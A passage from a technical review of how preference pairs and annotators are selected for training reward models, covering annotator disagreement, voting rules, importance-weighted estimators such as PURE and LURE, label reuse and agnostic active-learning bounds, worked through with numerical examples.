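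Measured agreement also falls when the two outputs are nearly tied. If each annotator has a 95% chance of preferring the better output, two independent annotators agree about 90% of the time, compared with 50% on an exact tie. A developer who switches from random pairs to near-ties should therefore expect lower agreement, even if the annotators are just as careful.

Agreement rates are also weak evidence about why people differ. The 73% agreement in the language-model projects that Kaufmann and colleagues cite could come from noise around one shared reward. But different preferences can produce a similar rate without noise. In the A, B, C example, two random annotators agree only 68% of the time, averaged over the three pairs. Asking the same person the same question twice would distinguish the two explanations. Annotators in that example would always give the same answer again, whereas with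 independent noise around a shared reward, they would contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other.

Siththaranjan and colleagues offer some evidence from human labels. They trained models that predict a range of rewards for each response, and estimated how much of the variation in reward the text itself explains. The figure was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels in HH-RLHF, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined. A second version of the model gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The figure fell in both versions when the labels were combined, so the fall is credible, but the levels depend heavily on the model.

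Evidence that human majorities form cycles is harder to find. Halpern and colleagues treat cycles as a theoretical possibility and give no measured rate, and the cycle in forced choices described earlier came from a language model. If a cycle occurs, the ranking depends on which pairs are labelled. In the earlier example with three annotators, two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Labelling all three pairs equally often gives the outputs the same reward. If the pair C–A is left out, the fitted model ranks A first and C last, and predicts that A beats C 80% of the time when the true figure is 33%. Leaving out a different pair puts a different output first.

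### Separate rewards for separate people

The most direct solution is to stop pooling annotators' labels and fit a separate reward function for each group. In the A, B, C example, the 60% then get A and the 40% get B, and each group's labels are consistent with a single ranking. This requires knowing or inferring who belongs to which group. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions on annotators' rewards, two comparisons per annotator can be enough to identify the types of annotator in a population, while one is not. In our example, one answer per person shows that A beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time, but we have to ask the same people both questions to learn that it is the same 60%.

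Splitting the data by group requires more labels, especially when groups overlap. Ten overlapping groups can produce up to 1,024 combinations of memberships, most of them with very little data. Brodkey and colleagues instead use one comparison per user to train a single policy whose output depends on the user's groups. They prove that this policy approaches the optimal distortion bound within every group at once. The number of groups adds only a logarithmic factor to the labels needed, although small groups still require a large total sample.

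They tested the policy on people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. In the worst-off group, the best fixed choice was 1.08 times as good as what the policy provided, compared with 1.28 times for Nash learning without group information. Rating four coffees is very different from comparing open-ended text, and the theory covers only one prompt with a fixed list of outputs. If group membership doesn't help predict preferences, the original bound applies.

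A developer who has no information about annotators can still model how much their rewards vary. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested models that do this on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the mixed labels preferred the harmful response 25% of the time. Scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its predicted range cut this to 13% for one version of their model, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell from 68% to 66%. Without that scoring, the same version preferred the harmful response 32% of the time, so the improvement came from penalising contested responses.

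### Choosing the pair and the annotator together

Rules that choose the pair and the annotator together, such as those in the statistical survey by Liu and colleagues, favour reliable annotators. But reliability is hard to define when annotators have different values. Suppose a rule measures it by agreement with the current reward model, which ranks A above B above C. The 60% group agrees with the model on all three pairs, while the 40% group agrees only on B over C and so scores worse than random guessing. The rule then sends more pairs to the majority, which fits the model even more closely to their preferences.

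Choosing annotators can change the true win probability of a comparison, whereas choosing pairs changes only how often each comparison occurs. When all pairs are labelled equally often, B ranks first as long as the first group supplies less than two thirds of the labels. Raising that group's share from 60% to 70% puts A first, however flexible the reward model is. A rule that selects both annotators and pairs therefore needs either a target for how labels are divided among annotators as well as among pairs, or a model that takes the annotator's identity as an input.

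Brodkey and colleagues draw a user at random and observe which groups the user belongs to. They then sample one output from the policy they would currently serve that user and choose the other uniformly from the remaining outputs. In their bound, the number of comparisons grows with m − 1 for m outputs, compared with m(m − 1)/2 when the pair is drawn uniformly. For 30 outputs, these factors are 29 and 435. Users are still drawn from the target population, so the scheme reduces the number of labels needed without changing whose preferences count.

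### Accepting the average win rate

Borda count may be good enough. Halpern and colleagues describe it as favouring compromises that most people find acceptable over outputs that some love and others hate. Critics object that this rewards blandness. In the A, B, C example, if everyone values a first choice at 1, a second at 0.5 and a third at 0, the average utilities of A, B and C are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, the same as their average win rates, so B is the right winner. B stays ahead as long as the 60% group values it more than a third as much as A.

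Borda count also never ranks one output below another if every annotator prefers the first. This guarantee can fail when the reward class is too small. Halpern and colleagues cite a theorem showing that a reward linear in fixed features can reverse a unanimous preference, even when it is fitted to every annotator's answer on every pair.

Anyone who accepts Borda count must still choose which distribution of outputs it averages over. The natural choice is the target distribution, but a selection rule that favours some pairs replaces it with a different distribution.

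## Can weighting the labels undo the sampling bias?

Weighting the labels can undo the sampling bias on average if the developer knows how likely the selection rule was to pick each pair. The fit then gives less weight to labels on pairs the rule was likely to pick and more weight to labels on pairs it was unlikely to pick. But the unlikely pairs have few labels, so the fit depends heavily on a small part of the data and becomes noisier. Whether the correction is worth the added noise depends on how wrong the reward model is and how many labels there are.

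### Why the selection probabilities cancel

Let t_ij be the share of pair i–j in the target distribution and s_ij the probability that the selection rule picks it. The importance weight of a label on that pair is t_ij/s_ij. With n labels, the weighted loss of a reward function r is

L̂(r) = (1/n) Σ (t_k/s_k) ℓ_k(r),

where ℓ_k(r) is the log loss on the k-th label. Pair i–j comes up with probability s_ij, so each term has the expected value

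Σ s_ij × (t_ij/s_ij) × ℓ̄_ij(r) = Σ t_ij ℓ̄_ij(r),

where ℓ̄_ij(r) is the average log loss over the answers annotators give to that pair. The selection probabilities cancel and leave the loss on the target distribution. This is true of every r separately, so it doesn't matter whether the reward class contains the truth. With enough labels, minimising the weighted loss gives the best-in-class reward.

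The argument assumes that the way a pair is picked doesn't affect how annotators answer it. If the rule also determines which annotators are used, the weights must use the probability of each combination of pair and annotator.

The earlier example had true rewards (1, 2, 0) and a reward class limited to (α, −α, 0). Putting 5%, 90% and 5% of the labels on pairs 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3 gave α = 0.60, which ranks the best output last. For a target share of one third per pair, the weights are (1/3)/0.05 ≈ 6.7 for pairs 1–2 and 2–3 and (1/3)/0.90 ≈ 0.37 for pair 1–3. These weights give each pair a third of the total weight, so the fit converges to α = −0.43, as it would under random selection.

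Beygelzimer and colleagues use a version for items that arrive one at a time from the target distribution. The learner requests each label with some probability p, which may depend on all the earlier labels, and gives the label a weight of 1/p. They prove that the learner converges to the best function in any finite class, provided p never falls below a fixed minimum. With a minimum of 0.05 in the four-group example, the learner would keep requesting labels from the neglected group and would give some of them a weight of 20.

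### Drawing from a pool

The derivation above assumes that every query is drawn from the same list. Developers usually label each pair in a pool only once, though, so the list shrinks. With N pairs in the pool, the obvious weight for the m-th query is 1/(N s_m), where s_m is the probability that the rule picked that pair at that step. But only N − m + 1 pairs remain at that step, so the expected weighted loss is their total loss divided by N, which omits the pairs already labeled. If a developer labels a whole pool in random order, the weights fall steadily from 1 to 1/N, and the estimated loss is about half the true one. Labeling the hardest pairs first distorts the estimate further, because every later term omits them.

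*On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) adds the missing losses back with a plain unbiased risk estimator (PURE). For each of the M queries, PURE takes the weighted loss and adds 1/N times the sum of the losses on all earlier queries. Each of these M terms has the right expected value, and PURE is their average. Oddly, it gives early labels more weight even when selection is uniform. With 500 labels chosen uniformly from a pool of 6,000, the weights fall from 1.08 for the first label to 0.92 for the last.

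Their levelled version (LURE) combines the same terms in different proportions to remove this drift. The m-th label gets the weight

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)s_m) − 1].

The fraction inside the brackets is the pair's probability of being picked under uniform selection divided by its probability under the rule. It is 1 if the two probabilities are equal and 0.1 if the rule was ten times as likely to pick the pair. Subtracting 1 gives a correction that is negative for pairs more likely to be picked under the rule and positive for pairs less likely to be. Under uniform selection the correction is zero, so every weight is 1. The factor in front makes the correction smaller for early labels, because all the later terms already include those pairs at their proper share of 1/N. With 500 labels from 6,000 pairs, a pair that the rule was ten times as likely to pick gets a weight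 of 0.17 if it was labelled first and 0.10 if it was labelled last.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that both estimators are unbiased for any function fixed in advance, even when the sampling rule adapts to earlier labels. LURE has the lower variance of the two under a mild condition on the rule. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) builds on LURE to estimate a model's loss from a few well-chosen labels.

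### What the correction costs

Bradley–Terry with linear rewards is logistic regression, which is a generalised linear model. In *Active Learning for Misspecified Generalized Linear Models*, Bach (2006) showed that importance weights remove the lasting error that selection causes when such a model is misspecified. He also gave the variance of the weighted estimate. Each label's contribution to that variance grows with the square of its weight, so a few heavily weighted labels can dominate it.

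The usual measure of this cost is the effective sample size,

(Σ w)² / Σ w².

Of 1,000 labels in the three-output example, 100 have a weight of 6.67 and 900 have a weight of 0.37. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 4,568, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/4,568 ≈ 219. This calculation ignores differences in how noisy the pairs are. Bach's variance formula includes them and gives α a standard error of 0.107, compared with 0.047 for 1,000 labels on randomly selected pairs. By that measure, the weighted labels estimate α about as precisely as 194 labels on randomly selected pairs.

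A compromise is to weight the labels only partly, for example by the square roots of the importance weights.

| Weights on pairs 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3 | Effective sample size | α with unlimited labels | Fitted ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1,000 | 0.60 | 1, 3, 2 |
| 2.58, 0.61, 2.58 | 649 | 0.06 | 1, 3, 2 |
| 6.67, 0.37, 6.67 | 219 | −0.43 | 2, 3, 1 |

Bach's algorithm looks for such a compromise after each new label by trying mixtures of the current weights and the full importance weights. It keeps the mixture with the lowest estimated target loss, including a penalty for noise. In his simulations with two-dimensional data, the algorithm did better when new queries started with a weight of one than with their full importance weight. Uncertainty sampling and two other standard rules, which he ran without weights, did worse than random selection and converged to the wrong parameters.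 These were small tests, averaged over ten repetitions. His proof for rules that adapt to earlier labels covers only correctly specified models, which don't need the weights. The proof by Beygelzimer and colleagues also covers misspecified models.

How much the weights help depends on how badly the model fits. In the three-output example, the unweighted fit is so poor that the weighted one is better almost from the start. The true rewards (1, −0.8, 0) from earlier are only just outside the class. With the same 5%, 90% and 5% split, the unweighted fit for these rewards converges to α = 0.98 and the weighted fit to the best-in-class value of 0.90. But the weighted estimate is much noisier, and by Bach's formula its mean squared error is larger until the developer has about 2,000 labels. A developer with 500 labels would do better to leave them unweighted and accept the small bias.

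Weights can also reduce noise. If a rule picks pairs with probability proportional to their loss, pairs with high losses get low weights, and the weighted losses are all equal. Farquhar and colleagues prove that PURE and LURE then give the exact average loss of the pool after any number of labels. No real rule can do this, because the loss depends on labels that the developer doesn't have yet, but a rule that predicts the losses well can make the weighted estimate less noisy than the unweighted one. In the three-output example, weighting makes the fitted α noisier, because the rule puts only 5% of the labels on pair 1–2, which has the most influence on that parameter.

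### Giving every pair a chance

Weighting cannot correct for pairs that the rule would never select. If some pairs have zero probability, the expected PURE or LURE estimate falls short by the total loss on those pairs divided by N, so a reward function can be badly wrong about them without increasing the estimated loss. Every rule that always takes the highest-scoring pair has this problem, because at each step it gives that pair a probability of one and all the others zero.

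Farquhar and colleagues suggest two repairs. A developer can pick a pair at random with a small probability ε and otherwise follow the rule. Or the developer can turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax, so that the chance of picking a pair is proportional to e^(T × score). The larger T is, the more often the top pair is picked.

The first repair satisfies the theorem but can make the selection rule nearly pointless. Suppose a developer sets ε to 0.1 and labels 500 pairs, one at a time, from a pool of 6,000. About 50 of them are random picks, with LURE weights that average 9.6. The rule chooses the other 450, and their weights average 0.04. The random picks therefore carry about 96% of the total weight, and the effective sample size is about 54. Discarding the 450 labels the rule chose would hardly change the fit.

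A softmax spreads the probability more evenly, but T is hard to set. Farquhar and colleagues used a T of 10,000 in their experiments with information gain. Very large values made the loss estimates noisier, while low values made selection almost uniform. Making the probabilities proportional to the scores also left selection too close to uniform for active learning to show any benefit.

The developer also has to record each selection probability when it selects a pair, because the probability depends on the reward model at that point and on which pairs were still in the pool. Without that record, the developer would have to estimate the densities of the selected pairs and of the target from the data. Van Tulder and Loog (2022) warn in *On the reusability of samples in active learning* that this can give unreliable weights. Farquhar and colleagues note that estimates of information gain are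 often noisy enough to make selection random in practice, but the developer can't compute weights from this kind of randomness because the selection probabilities are unknown.

### Do neural reward models need the correction?

Researchers who use active learning with neural networks seldom correct for the sampling bias. Farquhar and colleagues looked at 15 highly cited papers that use this approach and found that two acknowledged the bias and none corrected it. They also describe a Bayesian defence of leaving it uncorrected. MacKay argued in 1992 that Bayes' rule uses only the probability of the observed answers, so how the learner chose the questions is irrelevant. Farquhar and colleagues reply that this argument assumes a well-specified model.

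Their own experiments give a better reason for leaving the labels unweighted. For linear regression on curved data, LURE brought the fitted line close to the one they would have got by labelling the whole pool. They then trained a Bayesian neural network with about 80,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, using data with 100 times as many zeros as nines and 10% of the labels random. They started with ten labelled images and added one at a time, sampling each from a softmax over information gain. LURE removed the bias from the estimated loss of a fixed network without increasing the variance. Yet networks trained with LURE had slightly higher test loss and slightly lower accuracy than networks trained on unweighted labels. On pictures of clothing, on balanced digits and with another type of Bayesian network, the weights either made no difference or made results slightly worse.

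Farquhar and colleagues explain this by overfitting. A flexible network fits its training labels better than new ones, so its training loss is too low. Active learning picks hard examples, which makes the training loss too high. For the digit network, the two errors were similar in size, so they roughly cancelled until the weights removed the second. For linear regression, overfitting was negligible and the weights helped. This explanation fits the results but doesn't fully account for them. Training picks the function with the lowest loss, so a bias matters only if it is larger for some functions than for others. The two biases could cancel in the average loss and still affect which function training picks.

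Another, simpler reason to expect little benefit is that a network able to fit every label has a loss near zero under any positive weights. The weights therefore barely affect where training ends up, although they can still add noise along the way. *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (2026), a survey of learning from incomplete or indirect labels, reports that unbiased loss estimates can also lead to overfitting with deep networks in that field. The remedy is to correct terms of the estimate that turn negative. The parallel with LURE is only partial, because LURE's weights are never negative.

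Which case a language-model reward model resembles depends on its labels as well as its number of parameters. A linear reward on 4,096 frozen features can usually fit 500 labels perfectly, so with that label budget it behaves like the digit network. With 300,000 labels it can't, and it is much closer to the regression example. A reward model with billions of trainable parameters may be able to fit either dataset. Farquhar and colleagues argue that because a network as small as the digit network already gains nothing from the correction, more complex ones shouldn't either. But each image of a digit has one right answer, apart from the deliberate noise, whereas annotators disagree about preferences, and extra parameters may not help when they do. In the voting example with outputs A, B and C, the reward model had a separate reward for every output, and the allocation of labels still decided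 the winner. If 80% of the labels are on A–B and 10% on each of the other pairs, weights of 0.42, 3.3 and 3.3 put B back in first place, where equal labelling had it.

Two recent experiments show that weights can matter for reward models of realistic size, although both use them for a purpose other than undoing sampling bias. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses weights to correct for the policy's drift away from the outputs in the reward model's training data, a problem that *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also addresses. The correction retrains the reward model at intervals, giving more weight to the labelled outputs that the current policy has become more likely to produce. It significantly improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks, but it needs the probability of every training output under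 the original policy, so here too the developer must have kept a record.

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) reweights individual preference pairs and retrains the reward model to remove unwanted biases. It chooses the weights by measuring how changing each pair's weight affects properties of the trained model. The method could not work if weighting the training data had no effect on large networks. Neither experiment compares weighted with unweighted training on pairs that a selection rule picked, so they don't show whether the result for digits carries over to preferences.

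Weights are easier to justify for testing a reward model than for training it, because a fixed model can't overfit to the test labels. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) uses LURE to estimate a language model's loss from a few labels. For reward models, this would address the earlier problem that validation on the selected pairs can show a perfect fit while the ranking is wrong. The developer would choose some extra pairs with known probabilities, label them for testing only, and weight the results.

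### Reusing the labels for another reward model

Developers often replace a reward model but keep its labels, because labels are the expensive part. They may also select pairs with a small, fast model and then train a large one on them. Van Tulder and Loog call the first model the selector and the second the consumer. They say that labels are reusable if the consumer learns at least as much from them as from the same number of labels on randomly chosen pairs.

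Importance weights give the loss the right expected value for every function, including those that only the consumer can represent, but they can't supply detail that the selector never collected. Van Tulder and Loog show this with points on a line in four clusters, labelled plus, minus, plus and minus. The two outer clusters hold 1% of the points each. A linear classifier can't get the outer clusters right, so as selector it requests most of its labels near the boundary between the two large clusters. A more flexible classifier could get all four right, but it did worse with the weighted labels from this selector than with labels for randomly chosen points, especially when there were few labels.

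The same happens in the three-output example if the next reward model has a separate reward for each output. That model doesn't need weights, but with 1,000 labels split 5%, 90% and 5%, its estimate of the difference in reward between the best two outputs has a standard error of 0.26, compared with 0.11 for an even split. It would need about six times as many of the old labels to match the precision of labels on randomly chosen pairs.

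Large weights can also increase error. In another constructed dataset, a sparse ring of outliers surrounds two dense clusters. A few heavily weighted outliers often distorted a quadratic classifier, and with 1,000 points available its error was 3.7%, compared with 2.3% for the same number of random labels. Van Tulder and Loog say that this effect was hard to produce on purpose. But removing the weights also improved the results in quite a few cases on real datasets. In other cases the weighted labels were reusable and the unweighted ones were not, and the researchers found no way to predict which would happen.

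They also worked out what would guarantee reusability on every dataset. The selector must be able to represent every function the consumer can, and the consumer must be able to represent the selector's best function. With limited labels, these conditions are not enough, and the two models must be nearly identical. A developer who moves to a larger or more flexible reward model usually breaks the first condition. The labels could then be worse than randomly selected ones, though they won't necessarily be.

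## How many labels can be saved without assuming a correct model?

A selection rule tends to save labels early but reduce accuracy later. With few labels, most of the error comes from chance, and well-chosen pairs reduce it quickly. As labels accumulate, the chance error shrinks but the sampling bias remains.

### Where random selection catches up

Let B be the error of the best-in-class reward on the target distribution. Suppose random selection with n labels has an average error of B + v/n, where v depends on how noisy the labels are. Suppose a selection rule has an average error of B + δ + v/(kn), where δ is the sampling bias and each chosen label reduces chance error as much as k random ones. The two errors are equal at

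n = v(1 − 1/k)/δ.

With v = 10, k = 4 and δ = 0.01, that is 750 labels.

| Labels | Error above B, random selection | Error above B, selection rule | Random labels that would match the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.035 | 286 |
| 200 | 0.050 | 0.0225 | 444 |
| 750 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 750 |
| 5,000 | 0.002 | 0.0105 | 952 |

The rule never does better than v/δ = 1,000 random labels would, however many labels the developer buys. Raising the rule's efficiency k from 4 to 100 only moves the crossover from 750 to 990 labels, while halving the bias with k still at 4 moves it to 1,500.

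These values are only illustrative. A developer seldom knows v, k or δ in advance, and δ can change as the rule adapts. Importance weights remove δ but usually lower k. In the earlier three-output example, full weights gave k ≈ 0.19, which is worse than random selection at every budget. The theoretical question is whether any rule can avoid lasting bias while keeping k above 1.

### Ruling out candidates without bias

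In classification, where the learner only predicts which of two labels an item has, it can save labels without assuming a correct model. In *Agnostic Active Learning*, Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006) gave the first algorithm, A², that works whatever the source of the errors, including when no model in the learner's class is correct. "Agnostic" means that the learner doesn't assume the class contains a correct model.

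Like the elimination method described earlier, A² requests labels only for items on which its remaining candidates disagree. It labels a random sample of those items and computes lower and upper bounds on each candidate's error there. It drops a candidate only if the candidate's lower bound is above another candidate's upper bound. When the region of disagreement has shrunk by half, A² starts again with fresh labels from the smaller region.

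This avoids sampling bias without weights. Outside the region, all remaining candidates make the same predictions and therefore the same mistakes. So the candidate with the lowest error inside the region also has the lowest error overall, and the algorithm can ignore everything outside.

In the earlier four-group example, A² would soon narrow the region of disagreement to little more than the two small groups, which hold 10% of the items. In that region, the best threshold is wrong on 25% of items, and the threshold where the smallest-gap rule got stuck is wrong on 50%. It takes about 44 labels from the region for the difference between their error rates to reach two standard errors, compared with about 480 labels on random items.

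Balcan and colleagues prove that A² never needs many more labels than a learner that labels random items and uses the same kind of error bounds. For thresholds on a line, they also prove that it can save labels, by an amount that depends on η, the lowest error any candidate achieves, and ε, the excess error the developer will accept. If η is below ε/16, the number of labels grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, much as in binary search. If η is above ε, it grows as η²/ε².

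The first case rarely helps when the class fits badly. In the four-group example, η is 2.5%, so the developer would have to accept an excess error of more than 40%. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) reports that exponential savings usually require a fairly simple class and favourable noise, such as label probabilities that all stay a fixed distance from 50%. Near-ties between outputs violate that condition because their label probabilities are close to 50%.

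A² can sometimes find a nearly optimal candidate with fewer labels than it would take to measure that candidate's error, so a developer could have a good model without knowing its error.

### Why the saving is limited

Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that some problems require at least on the order of

d η²/ε² labels

from any active learner, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. (For predicting winners with a linear reward, it equals the number of independent features.) The matching figure for random selection is d η/ε². Active learning can therefore save a factor of about 1/η on these problems, but halving the excess error still takes four times as many labels.

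The hard case resembles a pool of preference pairs in which one common item has an obvious label and the other items are rare, with labels close to coin flips. With η = 5% and ε = 1%, the obvious item makes up 86% of draws, and each rare item gets its likelier label about 64% of the time. An active learner can skip the obvious item, so it needs about one-seventh as many labels. It still has to request many labels for each rare item to find out which label is likelier.

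The class in this construction contains a function that predicts the more likely label everywhere, so η comes entirely from noise. For preferences, this means that disagreement among annotators limits the saving even when the reward model is adequate. If annotators choose the better output 84% of the time on every pair, η is at least 16% and 1/η is at most about six.

Less is known about the opposite case, where every item has one fixed label and the class can't reproduce all the labels. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) lists active learning in this setting as future work and suggests that its advantage could be significant.

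### The disagreement coefficient

Whether an active learner achieves the possible saving also depends on how fast its region of disagreement shrinks, which the disagreement coefficient θ measures. If we take all the candidates that each differ from the best one on at most a share r of items, then the share of items on which at least one of them differs from the best is at most θr.

For thresholds on a line, θ is 2, because a nearby threshold can lie on either side of the best one. At the other extreme, suppose that for every pair in a pool of 6,000, some candidate differs from the best one on that pair alone. Each of these candidates is almost as good as the best, but together they disagree with it on the whole pool, so θ is 6,000. Ruling out bad candidates then doesn't narrow down which pairs to label.

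Beygelzimer and colleagues extend θ to other losses, including the log loss. Their learner requests a label with probability equal to the largest difference in loss between any two remaining candidates on that item. With T items, the expected number of labels is at most

4θK(L*T + a term that grows roughly as √T),

where L* is the lowest achievable loss, on a scale from 0 to 1. K measures how unevenly a change in the prediction affects the loss under the two possible labels.

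For a reward model, this bound is too loose to guarantee any savings in labels. If reward gaps stay between −3 and 3, the bound on K is about 21. The average log loss of 0.58 from the earlier example is about 0.19 times the maximum. Even with θ = 1, the first term is then about 16T, although the learner can't request more than T labels. The actual number of requests may be much lower, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

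Beygelzimer and colleagues saved labels in tests. They trained a linear classifier with log loss to tell handwritten threes from fives, using 2,000 images reduced to 25 features. With less than a third of the labels, it performed about as well as a classifier trained on all of them. On five standard datasets, a version that used ten decision trees requested 40% to 82% of the labels. Its error ranged from 3.1 percentage points lower to 0.8 points higher than that of a learner given all the labels. These five comparisons don't show how well a learner would have done with the same number of randomly chosen labels, so they may overstate the benefit of choosing which labels to request.

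*Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015) tested several such algorithms on a wide range of datasets. They typically beat random selection, by a margin that depended on how carefully the experimenters tuned them. Katz-Samuels, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Algorithms for Agnostic Pool-based Active Classification*, point out that the lower bounds supporting the disagreement coefficient cover only the worst case. Other algorithms may therefore do better on particular problems.

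### Is active learning always better?

For two decades, the general bounds for agnostic active learning included the disagreement coefficient or a similar quantity, so they showed a saving only for some classes. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) removes this quantity from the leading term, the part of the bound that dominates when the developer wants a very small excess error. For every class, the new leading term is smaller than the number of random labels required by a factor proportional to η.

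The theorem is less useful to a developer than the title suggests. With a modest label budget, the remaining terms may be larger than the leading one. The leading term can also far exceed a developer's budget. With 4,096 features, η = 16% and ε = 2%, and ignoring constants, d η²/ε² is about 260,000 labels and d η/ε² is about 1.6 million. The result also requires a new algorithm. It doesn't show that uncertainty sampling or information gain beats random selection, and the earlier examples prove that these rules can do worse.

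The comparison is also between worst cases. *Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2011) had shown that, without a correct class, there are random-sampling learners that no active learner can improve on for every distribution. The two results are compatible because an active learner can need fewer labels in the worst case and still save none on a particular pool.

### Designing for a model that is slightly wrong

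Classification bounds apply to the number of wrong predictions, but a reward model also has to get the size of each reward gap right. The closest older theory concerns regression, where the learner predicts a number. Box and Draper (1959) studied how to place experimental points when the fitted curve is simpler than the true one. They minimised the average squared error over the region of interest, including error from both noise and misfit.

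The tradeoff is easy to calculate for a straight line fitted to the curve cx², with x between −1 and 1 and noise variance σ². If the points are symmetric about zero and the average of x² over them is m, the average squared error is

(σ²/n)(1 + 1/(3m)) + c²[4/45 + (m − 1/3)²].

The noise term is smallest when m = 1, with every point at one end or the other. The misfit term is smallest when m = 1/3, with the points spread evenly. Moving all the points from an even spread to the ends reduces the noise term by a third, so k = 1.5, and adds a bias of 4c²/9. Random selection then catches up at n = 1.5σ²/c², by the formula at the start of this section. That happens before the second label if c is as large as σ, and after 150 labels if c is a tenth of σ.

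A compromise between the two designs does better than either. When c is a tenth of σ, the best m is about 0.62 with 150 labels and 0.40 with 1,500. Box and Draper found that when noise and misfit both matter, the best design is usually close to the one that ignores noise. A developer would therefore label pairs in nearly the same proportions as the target distribution.

### How many features can magnify a small misfit

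A misfit that is small on every pair can add up when there are many features, and work on linear bandits measures how much. In a linear bandit problem, a learner tries options one at a time, observes a noisy numerical reward for each, and assumes that rewards are linear in d features.

Suppose some linear function is within ω of the true reward on every option. Ignoring noise, let u_s be the misfit on the s-th labelled option, z_s its features and V = Σ z_s z_sᵀ. The misfit then shifts the prediction for an option with features z by

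|zᵀV⁻¹ Σ z_s u_s| ≤ ω Σ |zᵀV⁻¹z_s| ≤ ω√(n zᵀV⁻¹z) ≤ ω√d.

The last step uses a G-optimal design, which keeps zᵀV⁻¹z at or below d/n. More labels don't reduce the shift, because n cancels. With 4,096 features, √d is 64, so a misfit of 0.05 could shift a prediction by up to 3.2. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2020) show that, in general, a learner must try a large share of the options to avoid a factor of about √d.

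This bound applies to the error on the worst option, but a developer may care more about the average error over the target distribution. Random selection converges to the best linear fit, whose mean squared error is at most ω². For a G-optimal design, the same inequality gives a limit of ω²(1 + √d)². Optimal design protects well against noise on every option, but misfit can raise its average error much more than it raises that of random selection.

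### Leverage scores

Leverage-score sampling combines the idea of optimal design with importance weights. The leverage of a pair with feature vector z is zᵀV⁻¹z, where V is the sum of zzᵀ over the whole pool. It is high if few other pairs have similar features. The developer samples pairs with probability proportional to their leverage and weights each label by the inverse of that probability.

Suppose the pool has 6,000 pairs and ten features, each pair has exactly one feature, and one feature occurs in only 20 pairs. The leverage scores of the pairs with any given feature add up to one, so each feature gets a tenth of the sampling probability. If 500 labels are drawn with replacement, about 50 go to the rare feature, compared with fewer than two under random selection. Each of those 50 labels has a small weight, about 0.03, so they improve the estimate for the rare feature without distorting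 the average.

For squared error, Chen and Price (2019) show that on the order of d/ε well-chosen labels are enough to bring the average error within a factor of 1 + ε of the best linear fit, however badly that fit describes the data. This guarantee protects against an unlucky sample but doesn't make the error fall faster than 1/n. When features are common and evenly spread, leverage scores are nearly equal, so the method is close to random selection.

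The log loss is harder because how much a label reveals depends on the unknown reward gap as well as on the features. *Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression* (2025) shows that active selection can sometimes exponentially reduce the number of labels needed, but it assumes that a logistic model generates the labels.

### Multiplying the misfit by the density ratio

Tang, Sloman and Kaski, in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, study selection for regression models that need not be linear. They write f* for the true function, f̄ for the best function in the class and f̂ for the fitted one. The error on the target distribution is then

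E(f̂ − f*)² = E(f̄ − f*)² + E(f̂ − f̄)² + 2E[(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)].

The terms on the right are the misfit, the estimation error, and a cross term called error amplification or de-amplification. If the fit departs from f̄ in the same direction as f̄ departs from the truth, the cross term is positive and adds to the error. If the directions are opposite, the errors partly cancel, but the total can't fall below the misfit because f̄ is by definition the best function in the class.

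Developers can't compute this decomposition, since they don't know f* or f̄. Tang and colleagues therefore prove an upper bound, based on one by Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024). With high probability, the error on the target distribution is at most

C × [b² + 224y² ln(|F|/p)/(3n) − 2A] if A is negative,

where C is the largest ratio of target to query probability for any input, b the largest misfit on any input, y a limit on the size of the outcomes, |F| the number of functions in the class and p the probability that the bound fails. A is the average of (f̂ − f̄)(f̄ − f*) over the query distribution. If A is positive, the constant 224 becomes 128 and the last term becomes −√3A.

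The factor C multiplies the misfit, an effect Amortila and colleagues named misspecification amplification. In the earlier three-output example, where two of the pairs each got 5% of the labels instead of a third, C is 6.7. If a developer picks a random pair 10% of the time and otherwise follows the rule, C is at most 10. Unlike chance error, b² doesn't shrink as n grows, so under the bound, an error of up to C times b² can remain even when A is zero.

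The bound is loose for ordinary numbers of labels. With 1,000 candidate functions, outcomes between −1 and 1, and 95% confidence, the middle term is 0.74 at 1,000 labels, before multiplying by C. The proof also assumes that the labelled points are independent draws from one fixed distribution, but an adaptive rule doesn't choose points that way.

### Why the cross term changes sign

A positive cross term raises the error in the decomposition but lowers the upper bound. One reason is that the decomposition averages over the target distribution, while A averages over the query distribution. The other is that f̂ minimises the error on the labelled data. Apart from noise, its error there can't exceed that of f̄, so on the query distribution

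E(f̂ − f̄)² + 2A ≤ 0, apart from noise.

If A is positive, the squared term must be small, so the fit can't have moved far from f̄. If A is large and negative, the squared term can be large. When it is, the fit has reduced its error on the labelled points by moving away from f̄, the function that is best on the target.

The straight line fitted to x² shows this. The best line on the target distribution is the constant 1/3. If all the labels are at x = −1 and x = 1, the fitted line is the constant 1, which matches x² at both points. A is then (1 − 1/3)(1/3 − 1) = −4/9, and the squared term is 4/9. On the target distribution, the cross term is zero but the squared term is still 4/9. Adding the misfit of 4/45 gives a total error of 24/45, which is the sixfold error mentioned earlier.

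At x = 0, the best line (1/3) lies between the truth (0) and the fit (1), so a label there would pull the fit back towards the best line. Tang and colleagues call such points de-amplifying and want the rule to select them.

### A rule with three parts

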